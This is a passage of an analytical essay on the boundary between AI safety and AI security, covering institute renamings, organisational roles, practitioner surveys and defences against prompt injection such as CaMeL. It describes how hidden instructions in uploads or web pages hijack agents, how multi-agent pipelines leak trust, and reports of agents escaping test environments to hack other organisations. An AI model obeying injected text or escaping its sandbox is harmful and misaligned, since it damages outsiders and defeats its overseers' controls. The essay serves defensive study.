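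The second contrast is scope. Singhal follows the safety engineer Nancy Leveson in treating safety as a property of a whole system, including its people, while security operates at boundaries set by a policy, often around one component. But Singhal also concedes that these contrasts are "suited to the frameworks at hand, not fixed borders between disciplines", and that engineers can secure a whole system. Given that concession, the contrast loses most of its force against security engineering, since good security engineers already look at staff, incentives and the network around a model. It is still a fair criticism of anyone who tests only the model and then calls the whole system safe.

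The third contrast is when the work can end. Safety work can stop once society tolerates the remaining risk, at least until conditions change. Security work against an adversary who adapts has no such end point, so the owner instead chooses criteria for accepting the risk. This contrast partly repeats the first, since somebody accepts a residual risk in both cases.

Other authors disagree about whether safety or security is more settled. Qi and colleagues regard accidental risks as fairly stable once identified, and attacks as constantly changing. Sidhpurwala and colleagues call security flaws static, because they are in the software from the start, and safety hazards dynamic, because society's ideas of harm change. Both descriptions are reasonable, since Qi and colleagues are describing how often things go wrong, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues what counts as wrong. The office, for example,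 would need to revisit its forgery tests when forgers get better tools, and its identity check if fewer people hold driving licences.

Singhal's argument is about what the companies' safeguards should be called. Singhal does not claim that they fail, and grants that keeping dangerous tools away from a model can reduce real risk. The argument is therefore stronger about labels than about policy, since a company could accept all of it and change only the name of its framework from safety to security.

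### Cases that do not fit

A boundary between safety and security is most useful when people can use it to decide who should deal with a problem. Lin and colleagues draw it by whether anyone intended harm. Qi and colleagues also draw it by what needs protecting: safety protects the outside world from the system, and security protects the system from malicious outsiders. The two tests give the same answer in simple cases but not in harder ones.

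| Case | Did anyone intend harm? | What needs protecting? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant wrongly flags handwritten payslips | No, so it is safety | Applicants, so it is safety |
| The identity check turns away people without documents | No, but the office chose the rule | Applicants, so it is safety |
| Someone asks a chatbot to write a false letter from a landlord | Yes, but nobody attacked the chatbot | The benefit office, so it is safety for the chatbot's maker |
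| An AI agent leaves its test environment and hacks another organisation | No human attacker did | Outsiders, so it is safety for the developer and security for the organisation hacked |

Classifying the problem with the handwritten payslips requires knowing its cause. It looks like a safety problem, similar to Lin and colleagues' example of a medical AI system that is secure against data theft but unsafe because it is biased. But if a fraud ring had poisoned the training data to keep caseworkers busy with honest claims, applicants would see the same wrongful flags, and the problem would belong to security. Someone therefore has to investigate the cause before anyone can tell which team is responsible for investigating it.

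The identity check shows a gap in the intent test. At first the office did not mean to exclude anyone. When managers keep the rule after the advice centre has told them how many clients have no documents, the harm is neither an accident nor an attack. Harm that an owner knowingly accepts does not fit neatly under either of Lin and colleagues' definitions. The questions about purposes in responsible innovation are meant to find this kind of harm, which is one reason not to divide the whole subject between safety and security.

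The false letter is a case of misuse. The applicant types an ordinary request, the chatbot works as designed, and the harm falls on the benefit office. Lin and colleagues place much misuse in the overlap between safety and security. They treat a prompt injection that bypasses a model's safeguards as a security matter, but this applicant didn't have to bypass any. Under the guide to safety standards that Singhal cites, the case would be a safety matter, because designers are expected to plan for misuse they can reasonably foresee.

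Whether a harmful failure is labeled an attack may also affect who is liable for it. Qi and colleagues suggest that a US company could be liable for harm its model causes if it had no safeguards, but might escape liability if it had good safeguards and users deliberately broke through them. They stress that the law on this is unsettled, but a company would still have some reason to describe a harmful failure as an attack.

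The hardest case comes from 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, described growing public anxiety about out-of-control agents. For the hacked organisations, the incidents were unauthorised access, and their security staff had to respond as they would to any intruder. For the developers, they were unintended behaviour with no human attacker behind it, which makes them safety failures under Lin and colleagues' definition. Lin and colleagues give hackers, criminal organisations, states and malicious insiders as examples of adversaries, but not AI agents.

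Singhal would object to saying that the agents "went rogue", on the grounds that this attributes a gap in human judgement to the machine. Singhal thinks an incident report should also identify who gave the agent its goal, tools and connections, which is good advice for investigators. But Singhal also says that a model is rogue only relative to limits its makers set, and this does not fit incidents that harm outsiders. An organisation is worse off when an agent breaks into its computers, whatever the developer's policy allowed.

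Isolating test environments, limiting permissions and watching for unusual activity are standard security measures, but they serve safety as well as security because they work even when no person is behind the agent. *AI Security Priorities* includes such agents in its broad definition of security for much the same reason. Intent helps explain what went wrong, but it is little help in choosing controls.

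### Two institutes change their names

The UK set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in a new government, renamed it the AI Security Institute. It would study how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* says the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

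In the same press release, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he told MPs that the new name better reflected priorities the team "have always focussed on" (repeated in UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute*, 2025). His department would handle bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance (ways to check that AI systems deserve trust). Kyle (2025) also wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the change matched what the public expected of such a body.

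These statements are consistent only if the institute had never done much work on bias, which may be true. Sunak's promise shows that bias was within the original remit, but not how many people worked on it. Either way, the government withdrew a public commitment while saying that nothing had changed.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, told The Independent that it was unclear whether there was still a plan to deal with the harms the UK AI Safety Institute had dropped. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations". Khlaaf was more welcoming in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*. She was glad that the institute might examine military uses of AI, but warned that it might do even the security work badly, and that superficial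 checks "under the banner of security" could clear systems before they were ready.

Others supported the change or wanted a different one. SC Magazine UK quoted Suzanne Button of Elastic, which sells security software, who called a body to protect national security from AI threats "a logical and necessary step". Bhatti, in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, thought the institute still paid too much attention to narrow risks and should have become an "AI Solutions Institute" that helped people use AI.

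The new remit does not match any of the definitions above. Helping someone make a weapon is misuse of a working model, not an attack on it. Kyle also kept risks that come "from the models themselves", which Lin and colleagues would call safety. "Security" in the institute's name therefore seems to mean something close to national security. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) interprets the renaming as a turn away from AI safety to match new US priorities. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) says the name reflects a mandate covering both safety and security. Both are partly right, because the institute kept the most extreme safety risks but gave up social harm.

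People who want security to have clear limits need not object to a security institute that doesn't work on bias, provided that someone else does. Kyle named two programmes, but as he described them, one supports the development of remedies for bias, the other promotes responsible adoption, and neither tests the most advanced models for bias.

The AI Security Institute's first grant fund under its new name offered researchers up to £200,000 to protect critical industries, prevent misuse, and keep capable AI systems under human oversight and control, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. The institute has since become part of the Cabinet Office. The institute's stated mission is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", with no mention of security or bias.

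The United States removed "safety" from its AI institute's name without adding "security". *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Even so, the center's listed tasks were mostly about security. It would test AI for cyber, biological and chemical risks, look for hidden malicious behaviour in rival countries' systems, and help write voluntary standards. It would also oppose "burdensome" regulation by foreign governments.

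People disagreed about how much changed when the US AI Safety Institute was renamed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described it as having the same core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a move away from reducing long-term risk and answering to the public, and towards speed and competition.

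The center now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News reported in November 2026 that it had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and received $10m a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said the White House had recently become informally involved in supervising it. Some work continues in public. In October, the company Scale published a test of chemistry risks through a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced draft guidance on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. But members of Congress had asked about a different kind of work, the center's reports on how safely particular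 AI systems performed. The center's independence and willingness to publish probably matter more to the public than which word is in its name.

### Gaps between the two

Qi and colleagues accept that safety and security differ, but argue that anyone managing AI risk must explicitly include both, because people who use only one of the terms tend to neglect what the other covers.

Work on safety has sometimes left out security. US makers of medical devices already had to manage safety risks, yet the Food and Drug Administration had to issue separate guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress added a legal requirement in 2022. The US National Science Foundation funded research on safe machine-learning systems but excluded work on defending them from adversaries. In Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 model, Qi and colleagues found the word "safety" 299 times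 and "security" five times, never in a passage about AI security. Word counts are crude evidence, but the medical-device rules are a stronger example because both the Food and Drug Administration and Congress had to correct the omission.

In all three examples, people neglect security under the heading of safety. The critics fear the reverse, and the UK institute's treatment of bias is closer to that. Together, the examples suggest that work on either safety or security doesn't reliably include the other.

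Qi and colleagues also explain how someone who thinks only about attacks can undervalue a useful safeguard. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but skilled users can usually get around this training. It still reduces harm among the much larger number of people who never try to defeat it, even though a security researcher may call it a failed defence. Similarly, the office might add a prompt telling caseworkers to look twice at any handwritten payslip the assistant flags. A forger could exploit the extra leniency, but the prompt would still help honest applicants.

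Clear definitions matter in negotiations too. When the United States considered sharing nuclear techniques, it often found safety techniques easier to share, since security techniques could reveal weaknesses in its own systems. Chinese and Russian each use one word for both safety and security, so negotiators had to spell out which they meant. An agreement on "AI safety" could cause similar confusion if one country assumed that the term included security and another did not.

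None of this requires one team to do everything. Sidhpurwala and colleagues recommend "distinct yet parallel structures" for safety and security within one function that manages AI risk, and warn that organisations will miss risks if they manage the two in isolation. Their reasons for separate structures include the different skills and outside people each team needs, but they don't compare organisations that have tried this arrangement. Lin and colleagues insist on a boundary between the two, but they also want a single approach to risk, and teams that include security experts, ethicists, lawyers and social scientists.

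Almost all the papers favor separate definitions and some way to consider the results together, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. The benefit office, for example, could hold a monthly meeting to review how the identity check has affected both forgers and honest applicants.

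## Whether securing AI takes different knowledge

If securing AI takes different knowledge, as advocates of a separate discipline argue, skilled security staff should fail on AI systems until they have new training, and their usual methods should work badly. If it takes mostly the same knowledge, as supporters of ordinary security teams argue, the best defences should come from established security engineering, and experienced staff should need only a short introduction. People who want to combine security with ethical work, or to stop security from replacing that work, could accept either answer.

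Both predictions could also be partly right. The best defences might be old ones that experienced people fail to use because they do not recognise the problem. Answering the question therefore requires evidence about whether experienced people recognise these problems, as well as about which defences work.

### Catching attacks or removing the power to act

The benefit office could buy a filter that checks every upload for hidden instructions. Suppose the filter stops 99% of malicious documents and 100 of them arrive in a year. If each document has the same independent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is:

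1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or about 63%

A filter that stops 99.9% would lower the chance to about 10%. If a fraud ring then sent 1,000 documents instead of 100, the chance would be back at 63%.

Real attempts are not independent. A hundred copies of the same document will probably all pass or all fail, so an attacker who sends only copies is less likely to succeed than calculated. The chance of success is higher than calculated for a persistent attacker who changes the document after each failure and reuses whatever passes. Filters trained to spot attacks have repeatedly failed against persistent attackers.

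If the office instead removes the assistant's permission to change records, the assistant cannot change one, however many malicious documents it reads. Removing the permission also takes no knowledge of how a model works, though caseworkers would have to retype the income figures.

### Planning before reading

Researchers have looked for designs that protect an assistant without taking away so much of its usefulness. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from one principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful effects. They describe six reusable designs that follow the principle to different degrees. In the benefit office, the designs might work like this:

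| Design | What the office would do | What hidden text in a payslip could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The assistant turns a caseworker's request into one of a few fixed actions and never reads the payslip | Nothing, but the assistant cannot find the income either |
| Plan, then execute | The assistant fixes its list of steps before it opens the payslip | Change the figure that a planned step uses |
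| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns only a number | Falsify the number for that document, but not for others |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads the payslip | Make the reading model return a false figure |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a short program, which then runs on the payslip | Change the figure that the program uses |
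| Context minimisation | The software deletes an applicant's question before the model writes the reply | This design deals with hostile questions, not hostile documents |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten applications, including one that screens CVs, and reason about the strengths and weaknesses of each design without measuring them.

The best-known working version is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Debenedetti also helped write *Design Patterns*, so the two are not independent. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how CaMeL works. If a caseworker asked the assistant to read a payslip and record the monthly income, it would go through these steps:

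1. A planning model sees the request and a description of the available tools, but not the payslip. It writes a short program that opens the payslip, gets the income and enters it in the record.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the payslip and returns the income.
3. Ordinary software runs the program. It labels the income as coming from an applicant's upload, and puts the same label on anything calculated from it.
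4. Before the program uses a tool, the software checks the labels against the office's policy.

Hidden text cannot add a step to the program, so it cannot make the assistant delete the claim or email the file to a stranger. But it can still make the second model report the income as zero, and the program will enter the zero as planned. To prevent that, the office needs a policy for figures taken from uploads. Rejecting them all would also block figures from genuine payslips. If the policy sends them to a caseworker for approval, a hurried caseworker can still approve the zero.

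### Measured protection and its cost

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on an extended version of AgentDojo, a public set of 97 tasks and 35 attack goals involving email, banking, messaging and travel. They divided the tools among small teams of agents and ran 949 attacked tasks with each of five models. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it.

The average combines very different results for different models. Without protection, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, and never against the newer GPT-5.5. Better models therefore stopped these particular attacks about as well as CaMeL did, which supports the case for machine-learning expertise. Peters-Gill and his co-authors warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, because in larger tests, attackers who adapted their methods succeeded against every leading model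 tested.

CaMeL also made agents less useful. On a separate set of 112 multi-step professional tasks, it reduced the share that agents completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The planning model has to write its program without seeing the data, and stronger models seem to be better at that. In the *ToolFence* (2026) evaluation, CaMeL was also significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters, partly because its programs are longer than an ordinary request to use a tool.

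Those tests left out the policy checks in the last step. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL with and without them on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, and compared it with Randori, an agent of their own. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the model, they got these results:

| Agent | Tasks completed when nobody attacked | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
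| CaMeL, policy checks off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |

The difference between 32 and 36 tasks could easily be chance, because the sample is small. The fall to 18 is more convincing, because a second model also completed 18 of 48 tasks with the checks on. A different system also completed about half as many tasks on a messaging test when its designers switched on similar checks. The checks stopped very few extra attacks here, because separating planning from reading had already stopped nearly all attacks.

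Randori completed more tasks partly because its planning model may mark some untrusted information as acceptable before the agent reads it. Both successful attacks relied on this. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. The benefit office would have the same problem with a forged payslip, because a label can show that a document came from an applicant but not whether it is true.

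Similar methods can protect private information with less loss of usefulness. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) studied outsiders who got a personal assistant to reveal private records through apparently ordinary requests, such as help with a shared document. Earlier defences depended on the assistant noticing that someone was asking for private information. Shim and colleagues instead used separate software to check everything the assistant tries to write or share. In one test, leaks fell from 52.2% to 0.5%, and the assistant completed 72.4% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% under the most useful of the other defences. One step of the check still uses a language model to compare the private records with the proposed text, but outsiders cannot talk to that model.

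### Old ideas in a new component

A security engineer would recognise most of this. Removing permissions follows the principle of least privilege. Labelling data by its source and blocking data with certain labels at sensitive points is information-flow control, which computer scientists have studied for decades. CaMeL applies both to a component that can treat data as instructions. It also improves on the sandbox, an older and simpler method that limits what a program can reach. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, a sandbox that permits email will also let an agent send stolen data in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message based on where its contents came from.

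A program can reveal a secret by skipping an instruction, if the secret determines whether the instruction runs. Information-flow researchers described this problem decades ago. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL missed some leaks of this kind because it updates a label only when it carries out an instruction. They built Randori in a small programming language of their own and used a proof checker to show that the language's labels close such gaps. This is strong evidence that established knowledge applies to AI agents, but it is specialised knowledge that many working security engineers have probably never needed.

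Applying an old rule can also require new knowledge. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, but an attack still succeeded. One agent fetched records from a database, another summarised them, and a third received the summary as part of its instructions. The third agent therefore trusted text that the first two had treated as untrusted data. The researchers then made the agents send instructions and data separately, and no attack in their tests succeeded.

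The benefit office could make the same mistake if one agent summarised payslips and asked another to update the records. A security engineer would know to distrust an applicant's upload, but would have to learn that a summary of it by the office's own agent deserves no more trust.

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) shows how experienced developers can miss such points. In 2025 the IBM Research team attacked two commercial agent products, with permission, and in both cases ran their own commands on the computers hosting the agents. They describe many weaknesses in AI agents as "not fundamentally novel".

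One of the products suggested fixes for software bugs. Its developers treated a user's decision to start the agent as consent to everything it did, but the testers put instructions on the page that were invisible to the user. The developers had also trusted cloud infrastructure that already hosted ordinary applications. The infrastructure's monitoring did not flag the attack because the commands came from a trusted internal service instead of an outside address.

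Most of the recommended remedies are familiar, such as isolating the agent, limiting its permissions and network access, checking its inputs and outputs, and keeping better logs. Eykholt and colleagues want researchers to package these protections so that developers can use them without becoming experts in prompt injection. Two tests by one company cannot show how common the mistakes are, and the people who made them were product developers, who may have known less about security than a security team would. But the tests do show that old methods can fail because of a wrong assumption about what an agent is, and can work once someone corrects it.

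### Attacks outside the laboratory

How much specialised knowledge defenders need depends partly on what attackers do. Much academic work on attacking models uses gradients, which show how to change each part of an input to push the model towards a chosen answer. Calculating them normally requires access to the model's parameters. In 2023 Apruzzese and colleagues, a group from industry and universities, argued that "real attackers don't compute gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that the group had been unable to identify an attacker who did. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still relies on the group's conclusion for systems that detect network intruders, and adds that real attackers rarely have the access they would need. But the failure to find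 such attackers does not prove that there are none, because a victim might never learn how an attacker designed an input that fooled the model.

People have certainly attacked AI systems by simpler means. Besides the hostile users who corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay, *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) mentions attackers who taught a malware-detection service to flag harmless files, and others who fooled the face-recognition system of Ant Group, a Chinese financial company, to impersonate its customers. Some other supposedly real cases are less convincing. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published examples and found that some were demonstrations by academics that criminals had no obvious reason to repeat. It argues that better design of the surrounding system could have reduced the risk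 in such cases.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 partly confirms this picture. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts, reports that relatively few attacks on working AI systems are on record. Attackers still prefer phishing, stolen passwords and tampering with suppliers' software, because these are cheaper and more reliable. The paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim, so it is not independent confirmation. Developers also report familiar problems. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) analysed 753 security posts from two sites where developers share code and models, and found that incompatible software components and unsafe file loading were among the most frequent problems.

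The main change since 2023 is the spread of AI agents. Pustozerova and colleagues describe a growing number of incidents and officially catalogued flaws involving them. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) reports that Microsoft's security response centre calls indirect prompt injection one of the most common techniques in real incidents. Prompt injection fits Apruzzese's claim that attackers choose easy methods, because it needs no gradients, but it also shows that an easy attack can now be specific to AI.

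Nobody can yet reliably measure how often AI systems are attacked. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,366 separate incidents in March 2026, but these cover every kind of harm, including accidents and misuse. Companies also have reasons to keep successful attacks quiet.

### What practitioners know

Studies of practitioners show large gaps in knowledge, though mostly among people who build AI systems, not people who secure them. Mink and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through the freelancing site Upwork. Almost none had tested a model against an attacker before release, and none monitored models for attacks. Several believed that machine learning and security were completely separate fields.

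Mink and his co-authors identify three barriers. First, employers gave practitioners little reason to learn about attacks, and the available material was mostly research papers. Second, practitioners could not judge how much risk their own systems faced. Third, companies left it unclear who should defend a model and kept the security and machine-learning teams apart. New training would help with the first two, but not much with the third.

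Two larger surveys asked about threats. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that those who already knew something about machine-learning security saw the threats differently from those who didn't. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) asked 271 people who worked with AI what outsiders could reach in their systems, and compared the answers with researchers' assumptions.

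All six kinds of attack in the second survey were possible against some of the systems, but researchers had often assumed that attackers had more access than was realistic. In 13 of 16 published studies of data poisoning, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Only 6.6% of the practitioners said that outsiders could reach their training data directly, though many also used data from public sources. Nearly half adapted models that someone else had trained, which gives attackers another opportunity. A course based only on the research literature could therefore teach people to defend against attackers they are unlikely to face. The survey took place between April and July 2023, before agents were common, and excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT.

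Evidence about security staff is thinner and older. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), based on interviews at 28 organisations, reports that many security analysts wrongly expected popular machine-learning software to resist manipulation already. Advocates of a separate discipline would predict this kind of mistake, which resembles the confusion with SQL injection that David C set out to correct. But nobody checked how the same people performed once someone had explained the problem.

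A small recent study points the other way. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* and found that those with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning. A background in machine learning made no clear difference. This suggests that security training teaches people to look for attackers even in unfamiliar systems. But with only 12 people, a few different answers could have changed the result, and the researchers recruited some of them through a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. The survey also measured concern, which doesn't establish that an engineer can choose the right defence.

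Practitioners mostly turn to defences they already know. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) reports on 15 interviews, 13 of which discussed defences. All 13 interviewees mentioned ordinary ones such as passwords, encryption and sandboxes, while defences specific to machine learning came up in eight interviews. Putting ordinary defences first is sensible if attackers mainly steal passwords.

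### How much is new

The evidence on defences supports the OWASP AI Exchange's view that an organisation using someone else's model needs mostly familiar controls. The best-tested defences against prompt injection limit permissions and track data, without changing the model. Staff also need to know how prompt injection differs from older attacks, that a model's summaries are no safer than the text behind them, and that a person may approve something without seeing everything the model read. An experienced engineer could probably learn this in days, although building a system like CaMeL would take much longer.

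The supplier needs more new knowledge for work inside the model, and GPT-5.5's results suggest that this work can make a large difference. There is less evidence that this knowledge belongs to a separate discipline. Machine-learning engineers already have some of it, and nobody has shown that a mixed team does worse than a team of AI security specialists.

A randomised trial could test whether securing AI takes different knowledge. Researchers would recruit experienced security engineers with no background in machine learning and give half of them a week's course on AI security. The other half would spend the week on general security. Both groups, along with machine-learning engineers and established AI security specialists, would then try to find and fix planted flaws in the same systems. Some flaws would be ordinary, such as an unprotected password, and others would be specific to AI. Professional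 attackers would try to break each repair without knowing which group had made it, and the researchers would measure how useful the repaired system still was.

Organisations could reasonably leave AI security to their existing teams if the week's course closed most of the gap with the specialists. The case for a separate discipline would be much stronger if the gap remained. The researchers would need to report results for agents and for work inside the model separately, since they may differ. They should also test everyone again a year later on an attack invented in the meantime, to see who had learned principles rather than a list of known attacks.

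Such a trial would have to be much larger than most of the interview studies. Suppose 50% of the engineers who didn't take the course could fix a particular flaw, and 70% of those who took it could. The researchers would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

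## Who should do the work and who should decide

An organisation has to decide who does each task and who has the final say on it. Even an engineer who fully understands prompt injection cannot protect the benefit office if a manager can ignore them on launch day. Job titles are a poor place to start because the same title can cover different work in two companies, while the tasks themselves vary much less.

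### Eight tasks

| Task | What it means at the benefit office | What it requires most |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Write down who might attack the assistant, how, and what would follow | Knowledge of attackers and of the office's systems |
| Building controls | Limit the assistant's permissions and log its changes | Engineering skill |
| Testing | Upload hidden text, forgeries and genuine handwritten payslips | Freedom to report a failure |
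| Assessing social effects | Compare error rates and estimate whom the identity check would exclude | Research skill and access to data |
| Hearing from affected people | Meet applicants and the advice centre while the design can still change | Their trust, and a manager who has to reply |
| Accepting residual risk | Decide in writing whether the office can live with what remains | Control of the service and its budget |
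| Stopping a service | Switch the assistant off | Speed, and permission given in advance |
| Independent checking | Find out whether everyone did what they said they did | Distance from the people who did the work |

One capable person in a small office could do the threat modelling, build some of the controls and help assess the social effects. However well trained, that person would still need to be given the authority to accept a risk or stop a service.

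It is unwise to give some combinations of tasks to the same person. Engineers who test only their own controls tend to try the attacks they had in mind when they built those controls. A project manager whose next promotion depends on the launch date is the wrong person to decide whether the remaining risk is small enough.

Security staff should not normally accept residual risk. They can estimate how often hidden text will get past a benefits office's defences, but they do not run the benefit service or explain missed payments to families. The head of benefits does, and should make the decision. The head of benefits may not understand the risk, but a security engineer can solve much of this by describing it in terms of claims. For example, a benefits manager can decide whether to accept the risk if told that one altered payslip in 50 could lead a caseworker to approve the wrong income, and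 that the office would probably take six weeks to notice. Telling the manager that "the assistant is vulnerable to indirect prompt injection" is little help.

### Seven posts

Companies define these posts in different ways. The definitions here match each post's decision rights to its tasks.

| Post | Main tasks | What the holder should be able to decide | What the holder should leave to others |
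|---|---|---|---|
| AI security engineer | Writes threat models for AI systems and builds controls | How a control works, and whether a release has passed the agreed security tests | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| AI red team | Attacks the system as an adversary or hostile user would | What to test, and what to report | Which problems to fix |
| Head of AI security | Sets security requirements for AI and assigns the specialists | Whether a system meets those requirements | Whether a service is worth its risks |
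| CISO (chief information security officer) | Runs the organisation's security as a whole | Security policy, and whether to disconnect a system during an attack | How much inconvenience or exclusion the public should bear |
| Responsible AI lead | Assesses social effects and arranges for affected people to be heard | Whether an assessment is complete, and whether to refer a project to senior managers | Whether a control would stop an attacker |
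| Chief AI officer | Plans where the organisation uses AI | Which AI projects to fund | Whether those projects have passed their checks |
| Internal auditor | Checks controls and decisions after other people have made them | What to examine, and what to tell the board | How to design or run a control |

Whoever runs the service should accept most of the risk, so the table does not list that person. An organisation could fill all seven posts in the table and still have nobody who has agreed to answer for the assistant's mistakes.

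Two of the posts also carry a conflict of interest. A chief AI officer's job is usually to get an organisation to use more AI, so someone else needs to confirm that each project is ready. An internal auditor who helps to design a control will later have to judge their own advice.

A post can also bring blame without authority. TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026) warns that where nobody clearly owns AI risk, companies could blame their CISOs for incidents the CISOs had no power to prevent. Giving someone the title "head of AI security" does not remove the limits that security staff have long faced. A 2020 study of corporate security staff in four Australian organisations, cited in *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?* (Yener, Hassan and Bashir, 2026), found a ceiling on their promotion and described their work as a specialist function with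 limited reach among executives.

### How companies have filled the posts

The most detailed recent figures come from a survey by IANS, which sells security research and advice, and Artico Search, which recruits executives. Both have an interest in the result. Artico, for example, can earn fees when companies create senior posts. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 514 CISOs answered the survey's questions on AI.

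Among companies with revenue of $10bn or more, 65% had a head of AI security, with 18% making it a dedicated post and 47% combining it with another leadership job. Hinton's breakdown shows that 44% of companies with revenue below $1bn also had one in some form, with 6% making it a dedicated post and 38% combining it with another job. *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* (Coker, 2026) gives the share as 6% for these companies and 9% for those between $1bn and $10bn. These figures make the role look rare outside the largest firms because the 6% covers only dedicated posts, and the 9% probably does too.

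The CISOs also said which executive was mainly accountable for AI governance, meaning how the company oversees its use of AI as a whole:

| Company revenue | CISOs who answered | CISO accountable | Chief information officer accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1bn | 249 | 26% | 20% |
| $1bn to $10bn | 192 | 11% | 38% |
| $10bn or more | 73 | 7% | 18% |

In the largest companies, the accountable executive was most often a chief AI officer or head of AI (22%). Coker reports that between 14% and 19% of companies had no single accountable executive, while Hinton puts the range at 15% to 19%. Only 21% of the largest companies and 9% of the others had a fully working board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI, and between 43% and 48% did not plan to have one.

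The figures for the largest companies are rough. Even if the 73 CISOs were a random sample, the 65% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The 18% with a dedicated head of AI security is about 13 companies, and the chief AI officer's lead over the chief information officer is about three companies. The answers also come only from CISOs, who may not know exactly what their colleagues have agreed to do.

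Accountability for security decisions is also unsettled. Zeltser and Sounil Yu surveyed more than 300 security professionals about how their organisations secure AI (Zeltser, 2026, *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*). The CISO or central security leadership was primarily accountable in fewer than half of the organisations. One in eight respondents said several leaders shared accountability with no main owner, and another one in eight said their organisation had not decided who was accountable.

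Respondents in the undecided organisations were about twice as likely as those with an accountable CISO to report no dedicated control for any of their AI systems or data. Zeltser suggests that many of these organisations have not yet made a deliberate decision about AI security. That is plausible, but the group was small, and naming an owner may not lead to more controls. An organisation that has barely started using AI may have neither an owner nor controls.

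The survey also gives some support to leaving the work with existing teams, because respondents most often secured AI with general security tools and processes they already had, and least often with products made specifically for AI security. But the parts that let agents act were the least likely to have their own controls. These include the credentials an agent uses and the prompts, documents and memory it works from, two of respondents' biggest worries. An existing team can therefore be in charge of AI security and still fail to cover these new parts.

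Writing an AI policy seems easier than finding people to test whether it works. IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* reports that 66% of CISOs had a dedicated AI policy, but 71% had not tested their AI systems.

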